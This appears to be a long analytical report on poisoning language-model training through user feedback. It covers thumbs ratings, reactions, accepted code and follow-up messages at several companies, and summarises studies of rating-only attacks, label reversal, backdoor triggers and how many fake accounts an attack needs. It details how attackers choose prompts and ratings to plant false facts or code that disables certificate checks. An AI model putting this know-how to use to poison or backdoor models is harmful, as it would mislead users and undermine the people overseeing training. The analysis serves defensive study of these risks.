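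The other rewards offered less protection than you would expect from their weights, because each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts. The safety reward, for example, scored answers to safety prompts, not the answers that the Love reward scored. Han and colleagues suggest that future training could count the Love reward only for answers that also score well on helpfulness.

In this experiment, training for Love mostly changed the model's tone. That fits the common assumption that feedback affects style more than knowledge, though people tend to give Loves to warm, encouraging messages. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so it would be a weak defence if someone made false claims popular.

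Han and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's scores for ten earlier model versions and those versions' Love rates. They propose using the reward model to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. If false reactions distorted the reward model, they would also distort both the training and this check.

Another Meta team was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for conversations with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict five kinds of user signal: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, Love, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only the predictions of continuation and thumbs-up, and used them to help choose training answers. For a real user's prompt, a model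 wrote several candidate answers, reward models scored them, and the best one entered the training set if its score passed a threshold.

In this arrangement, a false thumbs-up can only slightly alter a prediction that helps rank new candidate answers. It doesn't add the rated answer to the training set. The main reward comes from trained annotators who compare answers, and the reinforcement learning that follows does not directly optimize the predicted user signals.

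Nie and colleagues gave several reasons for keeping user signals out of that stage. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and click it on the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to give long answers instead of asking useful questions. People also click at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Some activities attract far more positive reactions than others, so a reward model can score well by identifying the activity instead of evaluating the answer. Version 12 had already shown the risk of relying too heavily on a reward model. The reward model rated it above its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons using prompts from user traffic, but a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9 per cent.

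The team also filters conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicate prompts, and limits each character to 3 per cent of the selected conversations. Removing near-duplicates would leave fewer conversations from accounts that all send the same prompt. The 3 per cent limit keeps a popular character from dominating, but none of the main constraints the team lists limits how much each user can contribute. After the public launch, Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, so an attacker would wait weeks for a result that takes hours at Cursor.

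### When a user's code becomes the lesson

The system that Dong and colleagues built at Tencent Cloud learns from the code users write rather than from ratings of the model's answers. When the company's coding tool, CodeBuddy, receives a completion request, the system records the code just before and after the cursor. It then waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes those surrounding lines. The system treats whatever code is then between them as the answer the model should have given, whether the programmer accepted a suggestion, corrected it or typed everything by hand.

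A second language model shortens the code to a suggestion that a programmer could check in seconds. A model-based check rejects samples with faulty syntax, passwords or malicious patterns. The system also gives less weight to statistically surprising code, such as large pasted blocks. The researchers give "poisoning" as a reason for the filters, by which they mean bad programming habits rather than deliberate attacks.

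They trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 of these samples. Over five months of improvements to the process, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Users outside the company accepted 37.55 per cent of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.01 per cent of the earlier model's. The gain reached people whose code was not in the training data, and a planted error could reach them in the same way.

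The approach assumes that programmers will correct the code because they are responsible for the result. That is reasonable for employees, and the training samples came from developers at Tencent Cloud, but it would not hold for a fake account. If a company collected the same signal from the public, an attacker could write both the context and the answer. The attacker would then be close to the position of a privileged attacker, except that the samples would still have to pass the filters. Accepted or corrected code can therefore give users more control over what the model learns than thumbs ratings do, even though an operator might consider it safer because it reflects real work.

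CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users, so at 273 requests each it received about 2.7 million requests a day. The 50,000 training samples equal less than 2 per cent of one day's requests. Most of what any user writes would therefore never reach a training set of that size, but each sample that did would make up 1/50,000 of the set.

### Follow-up messages as ratings

Most people don't rate an answer, but many react to it in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of developers' messages to Google's coding assistant. It labelled about 7 per cent of turns negative and 1 per cent positive, together about 13 times the number of turns with thumbs ratings. The labels matched human judgment in 75 per cent of the messages Nam and colleagues checked. They suggest using the labels to select training data, but they tested them only as a measure of satisfaction.

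The developers of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, did train on such messages. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. A model read each reply and judged whether the engineer approved of the assistant's previous work. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of the messages were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive. There were about 536,000 labelled rounds in total, so at most 19,000 were positive, and a batch of false praise would be added to a fairly small set.

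The Qwen Team trained the assistant directly, using a version of KTO that treats everything the assistant does between two user messages as approved, rejected or neutral. They chose not to train a reward model, arguing that it would compress users' varied wishes into a crude substitute that a stronger assistant would learn to exploit. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the assistant solved 59.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 54.2 per cent when it was trained to imitate the same conversations. This is good evidence that follow-up messages contain useful information, at least when experienced engineers write them.

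The judge also records whether each reaction was fair. If the assistant follows its instructions and the user still rejects the work, the judge marks the rejection as unreasonable. That could help counter falsely negative feedback, but the published training formulas use only the approval label.

Discarding doubtful data can also reduce performance. When the team gave rejected work no weight in ordinary training, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent. Reducing its weight by a fifth instead raised the score to 44.4 per cent.

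Reading approval from ordinary messages is also error-prone. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls such feedback a noisy learning signal in its title. In one message, a user praised an answer and then asked the model to continue from step 17, and the annotators labelled the message both positive and negative. Only 5 of the 443 messages the researchers labelled were mixed in this way.

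Honest users send far more follow-up messages than thumbs ratings, which helps a defender because the honest messages dilute the false ones. But training on follow-up messages makes everyone who continues a conversation a rater, including people who have never clicked a rating button, and the company has to rely on a second model to interpret what they meant.

### The documented paths side by side

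"Not stated" means that the company's paper, post or terms leave the point open.

| System | User signal | Path into training | Update cadence | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Direct reward | 1.5 to 2 hours per training step | Tab users by default |
| Cursor Composer | Responses to its work; full list not stated | Rewards; weights not stated | As often as every five hours | Users of Auto |
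| Meta AI experiment | Love reactions | Reward model, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 beside helpfulness and safety | Not stated | Users in the test groups |
| CharacterFlywheel | Continuing within ten minutes; thumbs-up | Predictions help choose training answers | About once a month | Users of Meta's AI characters |
| Echo | Code left in the editor | Direct imitation after filtering | Not stated | Tencent Cloud developers and outside users |
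| Qwen Team's coding assistant | Engineers' follow-up messages | Model judge labels them, then direct tuning | Not stated | Not stated |
| ChatGPT | Thumbs; other chats unless the user opts out | Terms permit training; method and weight not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude | Thumbs | Terms permit training; method and weight not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

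## What false ratings can teach a language model

A thumbs-up records only approval of an answer the user didn't write, so it isn't obvious that anyone could use ratings to teach a model something specific and false. *LLM Hypnosis*, the closest published experiment to a fake-user attack on an assistant, tested this with an attacker who influenced the model only through ratings. In the abstract of the revised version, Hilel and colleagues claim that "a single unprivileged user", meaning someone with no special access, can persistently change a model for everyone.

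### Three conditions for the attacker's prompt

Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to give other people a particular false answer to a particular question. A rating can strengthen only an answer that the model has already written, so the attacker first needs a prompt that produces the false answer. Hilel and colleagues say this prompt should resemble the target question and make the model reasonably likely, but not certain, to respond with the false answer.

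Given a prompt like that, the model sometimes writes the false answer and sometimes an ordinary one. The attacker approves the false answers and rejects the ordinary ones. The ratings look like those of a user who liked some answers and disliked others, although the prompts may look odd. The attack succeeds if the model later gives the false answer to another user who asks the plain question.

The third condition, that the prompt should not work every time, is surprising, but it follows from the formula that turns ratings into changes to the model.

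### How KTO turns clicks into probabilities

Most of the experiments used KTO, which trains on single answers marked as approved or rejected. For each rated answer y to a prompt x, KTO compares the current model with the starting one:

r = ln( π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. Before training, the two are equal and r is 0. If the answer becomes ten times as likely, r rises to about 2.3. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, depends on the rating:

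- **Approved answer:** loss = 1 − σ(β(r − z))
- **Rejected answer:** loss = 1 − σ(β(z − r))

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The reference point z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting version, and β, which was 0.1 in these experiments, controls how tightly training holds the model to that version. (KTO can also give approvals and rejections different weights, which these formulas leave out.)

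At the start, r and z are both 0, so an approved answer has a loss of 0.5. If training makes that answer ten times as likely and z stays at 0, the loss falls to about 0.44. The formula does not depend on who gave the rating.

Suppose a prompt leaves the model choosing between a false answer, with probability p, and an ordinary one, with probability 1 − p. When the attacker approves the false answer, the push towards it is proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already certain can't become more likely. The attacker can approve the false answer only when it appears, which happens in a share p of attempts, so the average push per attempt at the start of training is proportional to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely, but only about 0.01 when the false answer has a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance. Rejecting the ordinary answers adds a second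 push towards the false answer, of the same average size.

The second and third conditions were easy to meet. Hilel and colleagues report that their prompts got the false answer from Zephyr, a small open model, 68 per cent of the time and from GPT-5, a commercial model from 2025, 43 per cent of the time. Both rates are close enough to 50 per cent for p × (1 − p) to be near its maximum. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5 on the ratings, so its figure shows only that a commercial model will write the false answer when an attacker prompts it to.

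The first condition matters because the loss is computed on the attacker's prompt, but the victims will ask a different question. Training on one prompt affects the answer to the other only because the same parameters produce both answers. A small training step that makes the false answer more likely after the attacker's prompt also makes it more likely after the plain question, to the extent that both increases require the same parameter changes. This overlap is probably larger when the two prompts have more in common.

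### What a 7-billion-parameter model learned

The researchers trained Zephyr, which has 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary preference data and poisoned examples. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples (10 per cent) were poisoned.

One attack tried to teach the model that an invented animal was real. In a test, the model had to choose between a false statement that treated the animal as real and a sensible alternative. It chose the false statement 5 per cent of the time without the attack and 51 per cent of the time after training on the false ratings. The figure rose to 65 per cent when the rated prompts were closer to the target question. An attacker who could put the question, the false answer and the approval directly into the training data reached 97 per cent.

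The rating-only attacker therefore achieved between half and two thirds of the increase that full control of the data produced (46 or 60 percentage points, compared with 92). This is good evidence that ratings affect more than tone and style. But the weaker version of the attack brought the score only to 51 per cent, roughly what a model would get by guessing between two options. It removed the model's tendency to reject the false statement without making the model reliably prefer it.

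The researchers also tried to plant fake financial news, including a one-day fall of 9 per cent in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to a workshop poster by Hilel and colleagues, the model chose the false headlines 86.7 per cent of the time when forced to choose.

The most worrying result concerned computer code. A program connecting to a website normally checks the site's security certificate, so that nobody who intercepts the connection can pose as the site. The attack rewarded code that switched this check off. Afterwards the model switched it off in 60 per cent of its solutions to open-ended programming requests, which gave it no options to choose from. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company that looked only at such scores could easily release the model.

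### Why the false facts rarely came up

The invented animal and the fake news did not carry over to open-ended answers when the researchers used ordinary amounts of training data. Even with large amounts, the poster reports success rates of only 11 per cent for the animal and 8 per cent for the news, so most people who asked the altered model an ordinary question would not have received the false claim.

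A forced choice measures only which of two listed answers the model assigns a higher probability. If the attack raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the listed alternative has a probability of one in two thousand, the model will pick the false sentence from the list. When it answers freely, it will still write something else 999 times out of 1,000. Forced choice can therefore detect a change long before users would notice it. It doesn't measure how often the assistant would spread a rumour unprompted, but it is relevant when someone who has heard the rumour asks the assistant whether it is true, because that question also puts the false claim in front of the model.

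The two kinds of test also used different training settings. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a fifth of its usual value and went through the data three times instead of once. They did this partly to stop the model from collapsing under KTO. They therefore didn't show that the models behind the forced-choice percentages could also answer open-ended questions normally, and some of the gap between the tests may come from the settings.

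The scoring of free answers, on the other hand, could undercount poisoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored each answer about facts or news. Whether the answer repeated the planted claims made up 70 per cent of the score, and subtler signs, such as unexplained negativity about the subject, made up the other 30 per cent. An answer needed a score of at least 0.4 to count as poisoned, so one that was merely slanted could score no higher than 0.3 and would count as unpoisoned, even though the slant might also matter to a company accused of something in a false headline.

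### KTO and DPO reacted differently

Hilel and colleagues conclude in the revised abstract that the effects "persist under both KTO and DPO optimization" and so don't depend on the choice of loss. The DPO results support this only weakly. With DPO, the model chose the false answer 11 per cent of the time in forced choice and gave it in 5 per cent of open-ended answers. There may be an effect, but 11 per cent is not far above the 5 per cent that the unattacked model scored on the invented animal.

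Using r as before, DPO's loss for a pair of answers is:

loss = −ln σ( β( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ) )

The DPO loss depends only on how the likelihoods of the two answers change relative to each other. Training can reduce it by making the preferred answer more likely, or by making both less likely while the rejected one falls further. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss still goes down. An attacker's false answer could therefore be preferred over an ordinary one and still appear less often than before. This might be one reason for the weaker result with DPO, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause. The researchers also kept the DPO settings as close as possible to those for KTO, whereas a company would tune them for DPO.

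The small effect suggests that results for one training method may not predict results for another. Cursor, for example, trains on accepted edits with reinforcement learning, which these experiments did not cover. Nor is the small effect enough evidence to treat DPO as a safeguard. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, a 2024 workshop paper, studied DPO itself as a target of poisoned preferences, and researchers have since calculated which labels to change in a DPO dataset.

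### How much one user can change

The paper measures the attack in poisoned examples rather than users. Two hundred ratings are not many for one determined person to submit, but all the Google developers in the coding-assistant study together gave only about that many in nine weeks. Whether a single account could get 200 ratings into a training set depends on the product's limits, filters and retention rate. Hilel and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples and that ordinary data does not cancel it. The next section examines that claim.

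The experiments did not use a commercial training process. The researchers built the poisoned datasets with a program and assigned the ratings automatically, so the attack was never tested against a live product that might block accounts, remove repeated prompts or filter conversations. They acknowledge that commercial providers may already have filters that reduce the risk, and they contacted major providers about the attack. The experiments also covered only a couple of invented animals, four headlines and one security flaw.

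The result on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, can't be dismissed just because many commercial models are much larger. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested 21 models against poisoned preference data and found that models with more parameters were not automatically more resistant. It also found that the effects could spread to trigger phrases that were absent from the poisoned data. These tests don't show how a current assistant would react, because the models are now old and the attacker had more control than a user with a thumbs button.

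The evidence that a single user can change a model's behavior is strongest for code, where false ratings changed what a small model wrote in response to ordinary requests. For facts, a single user's ratings could make a small model more likely to accept a false statement that someone shows it. Neither result establishes that one person could do the same to a commercial assistant, but they do show that a rating can be harmful even though the rater didn't write the answer.

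### When the attacker also writes the answers

Earlier experiments gave attackers more power and produced more dramatic results. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who adds complete preference pairs, including the answers, to a public dataset that a developer then uses for training. The attacker wanted the model to mention a particular company, group or organization favourably or unfavourably. The six targets included Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees.

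The researchers had another language model write replies that closely resembled the best existing ones but included the target. They added pairs containing these replies to two public datasets: Stanford Human Preferences, which takes its preferences from Reddit votes, and a set of comparisons from Anthropic. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to the 349,000 original pairs in the Reddit dataset (1 per cent) and 2,000 to the 44,000 original pairs in the Anthropic one (4.6 per cent).

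The developer in this experiment used the data twice. First, the language model, which had 11 billion parameters, learned to imitate the preferred answers. Then a separate reward model learned to score answers, and the language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. The researchers repeated this second stage three times.

The attack succeeded in 18 of the 24 cases tested, which together covered every target, tone and dataset. In 10 of the 12 cases with a favourable tone, the model praised the target in at least 95 per cent of its answers, whatever the question. People would soon notice an assistant that mentioned Coca Cola in nearly every conversation. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they appeared in 3 per cent of answers or fewer even after three rounds. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about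 72 per cent, so that measure did not reveal the attack.

The attack succeeded every time the language model already mentioned the target in the intended tone in more than 5.3 per cent of its answers after the imitation stage. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker with less access, who could corrupt only the reward model, would probably need a language model that already mentioned the target about that often.

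A reward model can only score the answers it receives. If each answer has a 5.3 per cent chance of mentioning the target, a batch of 32 will contain at least one mention about 82 per cent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, only about 3 per cent of batches will contain one, so the reward model will rarely have a mention to reward. False Love reactions to Meta's chatbot would have the same limit, since they would change a reward model's scores without supplying any answers. The 5.3 per cent figure comes from a correlation across 24 cases on one model, so it shouldn't serve as a general safety threshold.

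### When the attacker changes existing labels

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied a dishonest annotator who can reverse preferences but can't write anything. The goal was to make a model's answers longer, since many companies charge by the token. The dataset contained 330,000 pairs of answers, with labels showing which answer in each pair was less harmful. The attack reversed 5 per cent of the labels, choosing pairs in which the losing answer was much longer but the unpoisoned reward model scored the two answers almost equally. For comparison, the researchers reversed the same number of labels at random among pairs in which the losing answer was longer.

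| Labels used to train a 7-billion-parameter model | Average answer length in tokens | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 63.1 | 7.4% |
| Random reversals | 73.5 | 13.7% |
| Chosen reversals | 85.6 | 9.9% |

The chosen reversals made answers 36 per cent longer on average and did less damage to safety than the random ones. The researchers could also link longer answers to a common word. When they reversed labels only for prompts containing "How", the model gave longer answers than the unpoisoned one to 70 per cent of questions beginning with that word and 54 per cent of other questions.

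The attacker in *RLHFPoison* writes none of the answers, and so is more like an ordinary rater than the attacker in *Best-of-Venom*. But choosing the best 5 per cent of labels to reverse requires access to the whole dataset, and an ordinary annotator or a user with a thumbs button sees only a small part of it. The random reversals may be a better guide to what such a person could do, and they still lengthened answers by about a sixth.

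These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because companies use much more capable models and more complicated training. Researchers still study which labels to reverse, however, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) turns that question into a geometry problem. The attack targets DPO on a fixed dataset. The analysis assumes a simplified "log-linear" model, which describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and learns one weight for each feature.

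Each label pulls the model's weights in the direction that makes the preferred answer more likely, and the pull is weaker when the model already gives the label a high probability. If that probability is 70 per cent, the label pulls with a strength of 0.3 towards the preferred answer. If someone reverses the label, it pulls with a strength of 0.7 towards the other answer, so the total change is 1.0. At 90 per cent, the two strengths are 0.1 and 0.9, which also add up to 1.0. Each reversal therefore changes the total pull by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far.

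An attacker who knows the dataset can calculate this fixed shift for every pair. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the shifts, and g is the total pull that the honest data would exert on a model that already behaved as the attacker wants, the problem is to find the smallest set of shifts that cancels g. Deciding whether any suitable set exists is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues developed two approximate methods. They also proved a lower limit on the number of reversals:

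number of reversals ≥ ‖g‖ ÷ (2β)

Here ‖g‖ is the size of the total pull. With β at 0.1 and a pull of size 40, for example, the attacker would need at least 200 reversals. Behaviour close to what the honest data teaches usually has a small g and needs fewer reversals than behaviour far from it. Reaching this minimum doesn't guarantee success, because the available shifts may point in the wrong directions.

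This is the same kind of calculation that researchers used to find the best fake ratings for recommenders, and it assumes a similarly well-informed attacker. The attack would suit an insider or somebody who had broken into the database, not a customer with a few accounts. The tests used synthetic data and shifts calculated from the Stanford dataset. The theory's exact result doesn't hold for a full language model, where the shift from each reversal generally changes during training.

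### Poisoning with prompts and no ratings

A company might ignore thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but still train on new answers to its users' prompts, much as Meta did in CharacterFlywheel. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can influence training only through prompts.

One attack exploits mistakes in how answers are scored. Some prompts lead a model to write toxic answers that still receive high rewards, so training reinforces the toxicity even though no user has approved it. The attacker selects or writes such prompts and includes a particular keyword to limit the damage to one subject. When the malicious prompts made up 1 per cent of the data, the model's toxicity score was up to two times higher in response to the keyword.

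Chen and colleagues claim that a hidden compromise is "potentially inevitable" wherever training uses prompts from users. That claim is much too strong, because malicious prompts made up a full 1% of the data in their experiments, and the attack works only if the reward model makes the mistakes it depends on. Even so, the study identifies a route that an operator could easily overlook. Users can still influence a model after their ratings are removed from training if their prompts determine which situations it is trained on.

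### Existing habits and new facts

A fake profile on a film site promotes a film already in the catalogue, so the recommender only has to move it up the list. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is to strengthen something the model already does some of the time, such as writing long answers, mentioning a well-known brand or omitting a security check. False ratings changed how often the model omitted security checks in open-ended use, and reversed labels produced longer answers without anyone writing new ones. Teaching the model about an unfamiliar animal was far less successful, at least when it had to mention the animal's supposed features unprompted.

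The comparison is imperfect. The code test checked for one short setting in a program, whereas the test on the invented animal checked for statements that a model could phrase in many ways. The study also included only one security flaw, which may have been unusually easy to teach. Still, the results are consistent with how ratings work. Ratings select among the answers a model produces, so there are more chances to reinforce the desired answer when the model already produces it fairly often.

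This changes which targets an operator should worry about. Obscure films were the easiest to promote on the user-based MovieLens system. No honest ratings opposed the false facts about the invented animal, yet the model rarely volunteered those facts. A lack of opposing feedback alone probably doesn't make an assistant easy to manipulate. The subjects most at risk may be those that few honest users rate and on which the model already gives a mix of good and bad answers, such as the security settings of a little-used software library.

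## Estimating how many false signals are needed

Whether a large user base protects an assistant depends on whether attackers need to supply a certain share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. If they need 1 per cent of the data, a company that doubles its honest feedback roughly doubles their work. If they need 100 examples whatever the size of the dataset, the extra feedback makes no difference. Experiments seem to support both possibilities, partly because researchers have measured different things.

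### Why recommender researchers count in percentages

Researchers usually measure the size of a recommender attack by the number of fake users relative to real ones. Lam and Riedl's smallest attack used 25 accounts, equal to 0.3 per cent of the number of real users in their MovieLens data. A percentage makes it easier to compare attacks on datasets of different sizes, and it reflects how fake users compete with real ones for influence over the predictions.

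But most users have never rated the film the attacker is targeting. Those 25 accounts added less than 1 per cent to the ratings of the most popular target film, which had 2,654. For a film with five ratings, they would outnumber the honest raters five to one. As with a plain average, the number of false ratings an attacker needs depends mainly on how many honest people have rated the same item, and a site can gain many users without gaining any ratings for an obscure film.

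### What one fake user can do

*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang and Li, 2023) tested an attack that used a single fake profile. The attacker didn't know how the recommender worked but could see every user's ratings, which many sites make public. The method gave the fake user up to 50 items, drawn from popular items and from items that real users of the target item had also chosen. It used influence functions to favour profiles likely to change the predictions most.

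The experiments used three datasets with between 1,208 and 2,928 users, and five target items chosen at random from each. For the dataset of tools and home improvement products, the table shows the share of users whose top 50 recommendations included the target.

| Recommender | One fake profile | 50 fake profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Item-based | 19.4% | 26.2% |
| Weighted matrix factorization | 0.7% | 6.2% |
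| Variational autoencoder (a neural network) | 63.6% | 93.7% |
| LightGCN (a network of users and items) | 2.3% | 3.4% |

Huang and Li don't report the figures before the attack. They were probably close to zero, because a single bandwagon profile left the target on almost nobody's list in these four tests. One well-designed profile could therefore reach most users of one recommender and hardly any of another, with the same data. Fifty profiles increased exposure by only a third on the item-based system but almost ninefold with matrix factorization. In 16 of the 21 combinations of dataset and recommender, one profile got at least half the exposure of the best competing 50-profile attack.

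One fake account may not be enough on other sites. The products in this dataset had an average of just over three ratings or purchases each, so a single fake user added almost a third to the record of a typical product. The catalogue had 8,491 products, and reaching the top 50 would be much harder among millions. The experiment shows that an attacker may need very few accounts when the target product has a short history, and that an operator can't calculate the number without testing its own recommender.

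### 250 documents among billions of words

The strongest evidence for a fixed number comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They poisoned the pretraining data, the text used in the first stage of training. Larger models are normally trained on more text, so the largest model in the main comparison was trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest.

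The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each dataset. Each document contained an unusual string of characters followed by gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when 250 documents were planted, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If success had depended on this share, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents.

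Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, the later training on chosen examples. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make this happen more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to the results describes the pattern:

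success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. As k grows, 0.9^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100 per cent. Dataset size matters very little. According to the formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned ones needed for an 80 per cent success rate by only about a sixth. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

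The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant only while other conditions stay the same. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised it from 20 to 90. Later training can also weaken the attack. Training poisoned models on 100 examples of German questions answered in English reduced the trigger's success rate to below 30 per cent.

None of these experiments involved ratings. The attacker wrote entire documents or question-and-answer pairs, and someone who could only rate answers would have less control and might need many more examples. The attacker also used a trigger so unusual that ordinary text was unlikely to teach the model what should follow it, and adding more ordinary text didn't change that. A false claim about a familiar subject wouldn't have this advantage, since honest users who often ask about the subject and rate the answers could counteract it.

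### Experiments that report a share

*PoisonBench* seems to suggest the opposite, because it reports its results by poisoning ratio. In one experiment, the attacker rewrote preferred answers to mention a target such as Tesla, and added a trigger to the user's question. The poisoned answers made up between 0.01 and 5 per cent of the whole preference dataset. How often the model mentioned the target grew roughly exponentially with that percentage. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, each additional percentage point multiplied the frequency by about four.

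The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model, but its formula doesn't support this for very small shares. At the same rate of growth, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data would make mentions of Tesla, which were very rare to begin with, only about 15 per cent more frequent.

The experiment can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples was responsible. The dataset stayed the same size, so the number rose with the share, from roughly 15 to more than 7,000. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to add ordinary data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, as Souly and colleagues did.

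Another *PoisonBench* result shows that the share or number of poisoned examples may, by itself, be a poor guide to an attack's effect. Two tests each poisoned 3 per cent of the data, with practically the same number of poisoned examples. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla in about 6 per cent of its answers when the trigger was a common question, and in about 94 per cent when it was a phrase that didn't fit the context.

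The share of false feedback needed also depends on the training method. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Their attack affected the finished models at poisoning rates from 5 per cent. A smaller share might distort the reward model without changing the language model trained with it. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* reports that 0.5 per cent was enough to create a backdoor with DPO, compared with 3 to 4 per cent in earlier research. However, that attacker could inspect the model and choose the most useful examples to poison, which an ordinary user can't do.

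### Diluting false ratings

Hillel and colleagues tested the dilution of false ratings, which makes their experiment more relevant to a public assistant. They mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, or one for every 100. The model then chose the false headline in 73 per cent of forced choices, compared with 34 per cent without poisoned data.

In the main test, 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, and the model chose the false headline 81 per cent of the time, 47 percentage points above the baseline. The diluted version had half as many poisoned examples, and they made up only about 1 per cent of the total. The increase over the baseline dropped to 39 points, but it would have dropped to about 5 if the effect had been proportional to the share of poisoned examples.

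The researchers suggest that false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly push it in unrelated directions. Suppose each false rating raises the score of a false headline by 1, and each ordinary rating raises or lowers it by 0.01 at random. A hundred false ratings would then raise the score by 100, while ten thousand ordinary ratings would largely cancel out and typically change it by about 1.

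This is good evidence that unrelated feedback provides little protection. It is weaker evidence about relevant feedback, because the ordinary examples came from a general collection of preferences. An honest user who rejects an answer containing the false headline directly counteracts the attack, but the experiment included no such users. The model was also fairly likely to accept the false headlines before the attack, so an attacker might need more than 100 ratings to make it accept other claims.

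### Why the two measures give different estimates

The estimate is much higher when the model has to answer without a list of options. In these open-ended tests, Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40 per cent of them poisoned, and the model didn't repeat the false facts or news. In a preliminary experiment with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it repeated them in 16 per cent of its answers.

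If an operator considers an attack successful when the false answer appears at least half the time, 100 poisoned examples were enough in forced choice, but 5,000 were too few in open-ended answers. The number needed therefore differs by a factor of more than 50 between the two formats.

The starting probabilities explain much of the gap. If you treat the forced-choice percentages as probabilities, a rise from 34 to 73 per cent means that the odds of the false headline increased about fivefold. That increase makes it the more likely of two options, but it would raise the frequency of a claim that appears unprompted in one answer out of 10,000 to only about one in 2,000.

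The open-ended tests also used a lower learning rate. The results from GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest that cutting the rate to a fifth might double or triple the number of poisoned examples needed, but the extra passes through the data would offset some of that increase. So the settings alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

Promoting insecure code took far fewer examples, so an operator should make separate estimates for different kinds of harm. For a model of this size, a couple of hundred false ratings could be enough to reinforce a bad coding habit it already has, while 5,000 might not be enough to make it state a false fact unprompted. Nobody has published comparable figures for a current commercial assistant.

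### From training examples to accounts

These figures count examples that reach training. An attacker has to submit more than that, because the company discards some feedback. If the company trains directly on the ratings it keeps, the calculation is simple:

accounts needed = false ratings needed in training ÷ (retention rate × ratings per account)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an attack needs 100 false ratings in the training data and the retention rate is 1 per cent. The attacker must then submit 10,000 ratings, which takes 200 accounts at 50 ratings each. The other rows of the table change one or more of these assumptions.

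| Case | Needed in training | Retention rate | Ratings per account | Ratings submitted | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 1% | 50 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Harder behaviour to teach | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Company keeps more feedback | 100 | 10% | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Company keeps less feedback | 100 | 0.1% | 50 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Busier accounts | 100 | 1% | 500 | 10,000 | 20 |
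| Quieter accounts | 100 | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Everything favours the attacker | 100 | 10% | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Everything favours the company | 5,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 5,000,000 | 500,000 |

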